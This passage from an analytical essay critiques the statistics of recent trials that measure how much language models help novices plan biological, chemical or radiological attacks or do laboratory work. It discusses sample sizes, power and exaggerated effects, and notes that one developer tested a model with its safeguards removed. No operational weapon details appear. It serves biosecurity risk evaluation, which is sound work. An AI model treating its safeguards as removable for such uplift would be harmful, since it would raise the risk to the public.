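This is better evidence of a benefit than the nine successes, but some of the steps record only that a person started a task or requested materials, whether or not the materials were correct. On the second core task, people with a model made their first request sooner than people without one, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. The 22 comparisons also overlap heavily, since anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones.

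The clearest result for a single task was in cell culture, where people with a model succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with a model and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, arguing that each reflects a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction for five tasks would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.01, which neither result would have met.

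### How Hong and colleagues worded their null

According to the abstract, the models "did not substantially increase" the number of novices who completed the procedures, although people who had them did modestly better. That claim is a little strong for a ratio that could be as high as 2.6. But when Hong and colleagues discuss the main outcome, they say in the same sentence that the low success rates limit what can be concluded from it. They also call the trial underpowered and warn against using it to estimate the worst-case risk. Such warnings were much harder to find in the 2024 reports.

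Hong and colleagues were less careful with a smaller null result. They argue against a simple link between model use and success because people who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. But the odds ratio was 1.39 for each standard deviation of extra use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data do not rule out a strong link.

Summaries of the trial can easily omit the caveat about power. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that 153 participants showed no significant improvement but modest intermediate gains. A reader who sees the figure 153 but not the figure nine will probably think the main result is more precise than it is.

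The models' mistakes may explain part of the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, reports that the models often gave wrong advice in the trial's transcripts. It concludes that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier, and finds that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. If so, a larger trial in 2025 would have measured the effect of the models it tested more precisely, but its result might already be out of date.

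### Large effects in small trials

Some much smaller trials have found clear differences. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of attack planning, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, the participants used Claude with its safeguards removed, and Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined.

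Nine people per group are enough to detect a large effect. The internet-only group averaged 25%, so the ratios imply gains of about 38 percentage points for Opus 4 and 17.5 for Sonnet 4. The strength of this evidence depends on what Anthropic meant by "plus or minus 13 points". The table assumes nine people per group and the same spread for Sonnet 4.

| Meaning of "± 13 points" | Standard error of the difference | Opus 4 gain, in standard errors | Sonnet 4 gain, in standard errors |
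|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 6.1 points | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 9.4 points | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Standard error | 18.4 points | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With so few people, a difference must be about 2.1 standard errors to be significant in a two-sided test. The Opus 4 result is convincing on the first two readings and borderline on the third, while the Sonnet 4 result is clearly significant only on the first.

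A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a workable plan. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes an earlier small study in which novices with a model did somewhat better than those without one, but even the best plan written with a model contained critical mistakes.

The largest reported effect comes from computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that people with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On a logarithmic scale, that estimate is 5.8 standard errors from no effect. With that standard error, the study had 80% power to detect a doubling of accuracy.

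Only 57 people took part, split between two study designs. Ten people without a science background answered many written questions, alternating between working with a model and without one. Each person served as their own control, so differences in ability largely cancelled out. If the model made no difference, all ten would do better with it by chance in only one of 1,024 such studies. The other 47 people had science backgrounds and typically did one long programming task each, either with a model or without.

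The weak point of the first design is that its ten participants may not represent novices in general, however many questions they answered.

The meaning of 4.16 is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold improvement on one set of questions as the most extreme case, which is hard to reconcile with a slightly higher overall ratio. The figures would fit if 4.16 were an odds ratio. In that case, a 10% chance of answering correctly would rise to about 32%, and a 30% chance to about 64%.

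The gain is large on either reading, and the type of task helps explain it. Language models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so a novice could do well by copying a good answer, which isn't possible in a laboratory procedure. Both studies used models from about the same period, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, so newer models don't explain the gap between their results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

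### Why small significant results are often too large

A small trial can reach significance only if the observed difference is large. With nine people per arm, the difference must be at least 0.92 standard deviations. If the true effect is half a standard deviation, every significant result in the right direction overstates it, and the trials with the most accurate estimates are reported as null. In 2014, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin named this overstatement a type M error, where M stands for magnitude.

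The table shows what happens when the true effect is half a standard deviation and researchers use a two-sided test at 0.05.

| People per arm | Power | Average size of the significant results | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 19% | 1.18 | 2.4 times |
| 25 | 42% | 0.76 | 1.5 times |
| 50 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.2 times |
| 100 | 94% | 0.52 | 1.03 times |

The exaggeration shrinks as power rises, so it nearly disappears when the true effect is large. If the true effect is 1.5 standard deviations, nine people per arm give about 89% power, and significant results are only 7% too large on average.

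Selecting results because they are significant can also lead to overstated effects. Anthropic's result for Opus 4 and the overall result from Zhang and colleagues were probably many standard errors from zero, and each was the main finding of its study. Selection therefore probably didn't inflate them much, though they may be overstated for other reasons. The cell culture result from Hong and colleagues is more suspect because it stands out from several tasks partly for being significant.

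The same caution applies to OpenAI's 2024 trial. If its footnote refers to the experts, readers know about the experts' gain in accuracy partly because it would have passed an uncorrected test. With 25 people per arm and a one-sided test, if the true effect were 0.5 standard deviations, the results that passed would show an average effect of 0.70 standard deviations. The true gain was therefore probably smaller than the 0.88 points OpenAI observed.

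### Amazon's result for biology

Amazon's 2026 trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack planning. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological plans. Biology showed the least uplift of the four. In the chemical part, people who revised their plans with the model improved the operational side but showed no technical uplift.

Sample size doesn't explain why only the radiological result passed. The radiological part had the smallest group using the model from the start, with 35 people, compared with 85 who planned without it. Before any correction for multiple tests, its minimum detectable effect was about 0.56 standard deviations. The biological part was slightly more sensitive, at about 0.50, but still found no material uplift.

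The null result for biology is more informative than most because the same method found an effect elsewhere. It still doesn't prove that the effect is negligible, since a metric counted only if it met Amazon's criteria in two comparisons. Gupta and colleagues also report that in at least one domain, the model significantly improved one kind of plan and significantly worsened the other. Averaging the two could have hidden both effects.

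After finding radiological uplift, Amazon trained the model further, updated its content filters and tested it again. The revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds, though that alone doesn't rule out a material uplift.

### A trial decided by one person

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a trial that the American company ran before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model from China. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan using only their assigned model. The trial had no internet-only control group, so it compares the two models but can't measure the uplift from either.

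Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The averages were 0.4 and 6.6, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The difference of 6.2 points is only about 1.1 standard errors. If that person had scored 100, the difference would have been fewer standard errors from zero, because a single extreme score raises the standard error along with the average. In a t-test, no score from that person could have made Kimi K3 look significantly more dangerous than Beam.

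Reflection AI acknowledges the small sample and the outlier, then says it can "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The data don't support that conclusion, even setting aside the missing control group. One high score in ten is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%. None of the Beam users scored high, but that would happen 5% of the time even if 26% of novices could score high with Beam's help.

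Reflection AI used the trial as one of several inputs when it rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which it uses when a model adds no material risk relative to comparable open-weight models. This standard differs from uplift over the internet. If each new model only has to add no material risk over the last, small increases can add up to a large one over a series of releases without any single comparison revealing it. The company says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

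Much of the other evidence developers publish comes from testing models without human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's new tests of whether GPT-6.2 can predict experimental results, devise methods in computational biology and carry out simulated laboratory work. The prediction test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Such tests can show that a model is capable enough to be worrying, but they don't measure how much better a person does with it. They may also stop being informative as models improve. Ho and Berg found that models had quickly reached near-perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk.

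### What carries over to 2024

The later trials differ from the 2024 ones in almost every respect that affects uplift:

| Trial | Models | Participants | Outcome | Result for biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Two, from summer 2023 | Teams with mixed expertise | Quality of written plans | Null |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | Experts and students | Answers to research tasks | Null after correction |
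| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 4 models | Contractors | Quality of written plans | 2.53 and 1.70 times the score |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Several, from mid-2025 | Novices | Completed laboratory work | Null |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Several, mostly from 2025 | Novices | Correct answers | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | One pre-release Amazon model | People with some training | Quality of written plans | No material uplift |

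The uplift in Anthropic's trial therefore doesn't show that RAND or OpenAI missed an effect. Claude Opus 4 came out about two years after the models RAND tested, and it may have helped people in ways the earlier models could not. The null result from Hong and colleagues doesn't support the 2024 null results either, because the trial measured laboratory work, which is a different outcome, and was itself underpowered.

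The later results give a better idea of which effects are realistic, and so of which ones the 2024 trials could have detected. On the first two readings of Anthropic's figures, Opus 4 raised scores by about two to three standard deviations. RAND's combined test had more than 90% power to detect an effect of two standard deviations, and OpenAI's trial would almost certainly have detected one even with its correction for 50 tests. The null results are therefore good evidence that the 2023 models did not improve average scores by nearly that much.

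At the other extreme, the cell culture result was a rise in success from 55% to 69%, equivalent to about 0.36 standard deviations if the underlying ability follows a bell curve. OpenAI's trial had about a 35% chance of detecting an effect that large in one cohort without correction, and about a 3% chance with it. RAND's trial had around a 10% chance. If the models of 2023 helped people that much, both trials would probably still have reported null results.

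These comparisons are approximate because a standard deviation means only roughly the same thing in every trial. A new trial could avoid that problem by adding an arm with a 2023 model. Testing older and newer models with the same participants, tasks and graders would show how much of the difference between the early and late results comes from the models and how much from the trials.
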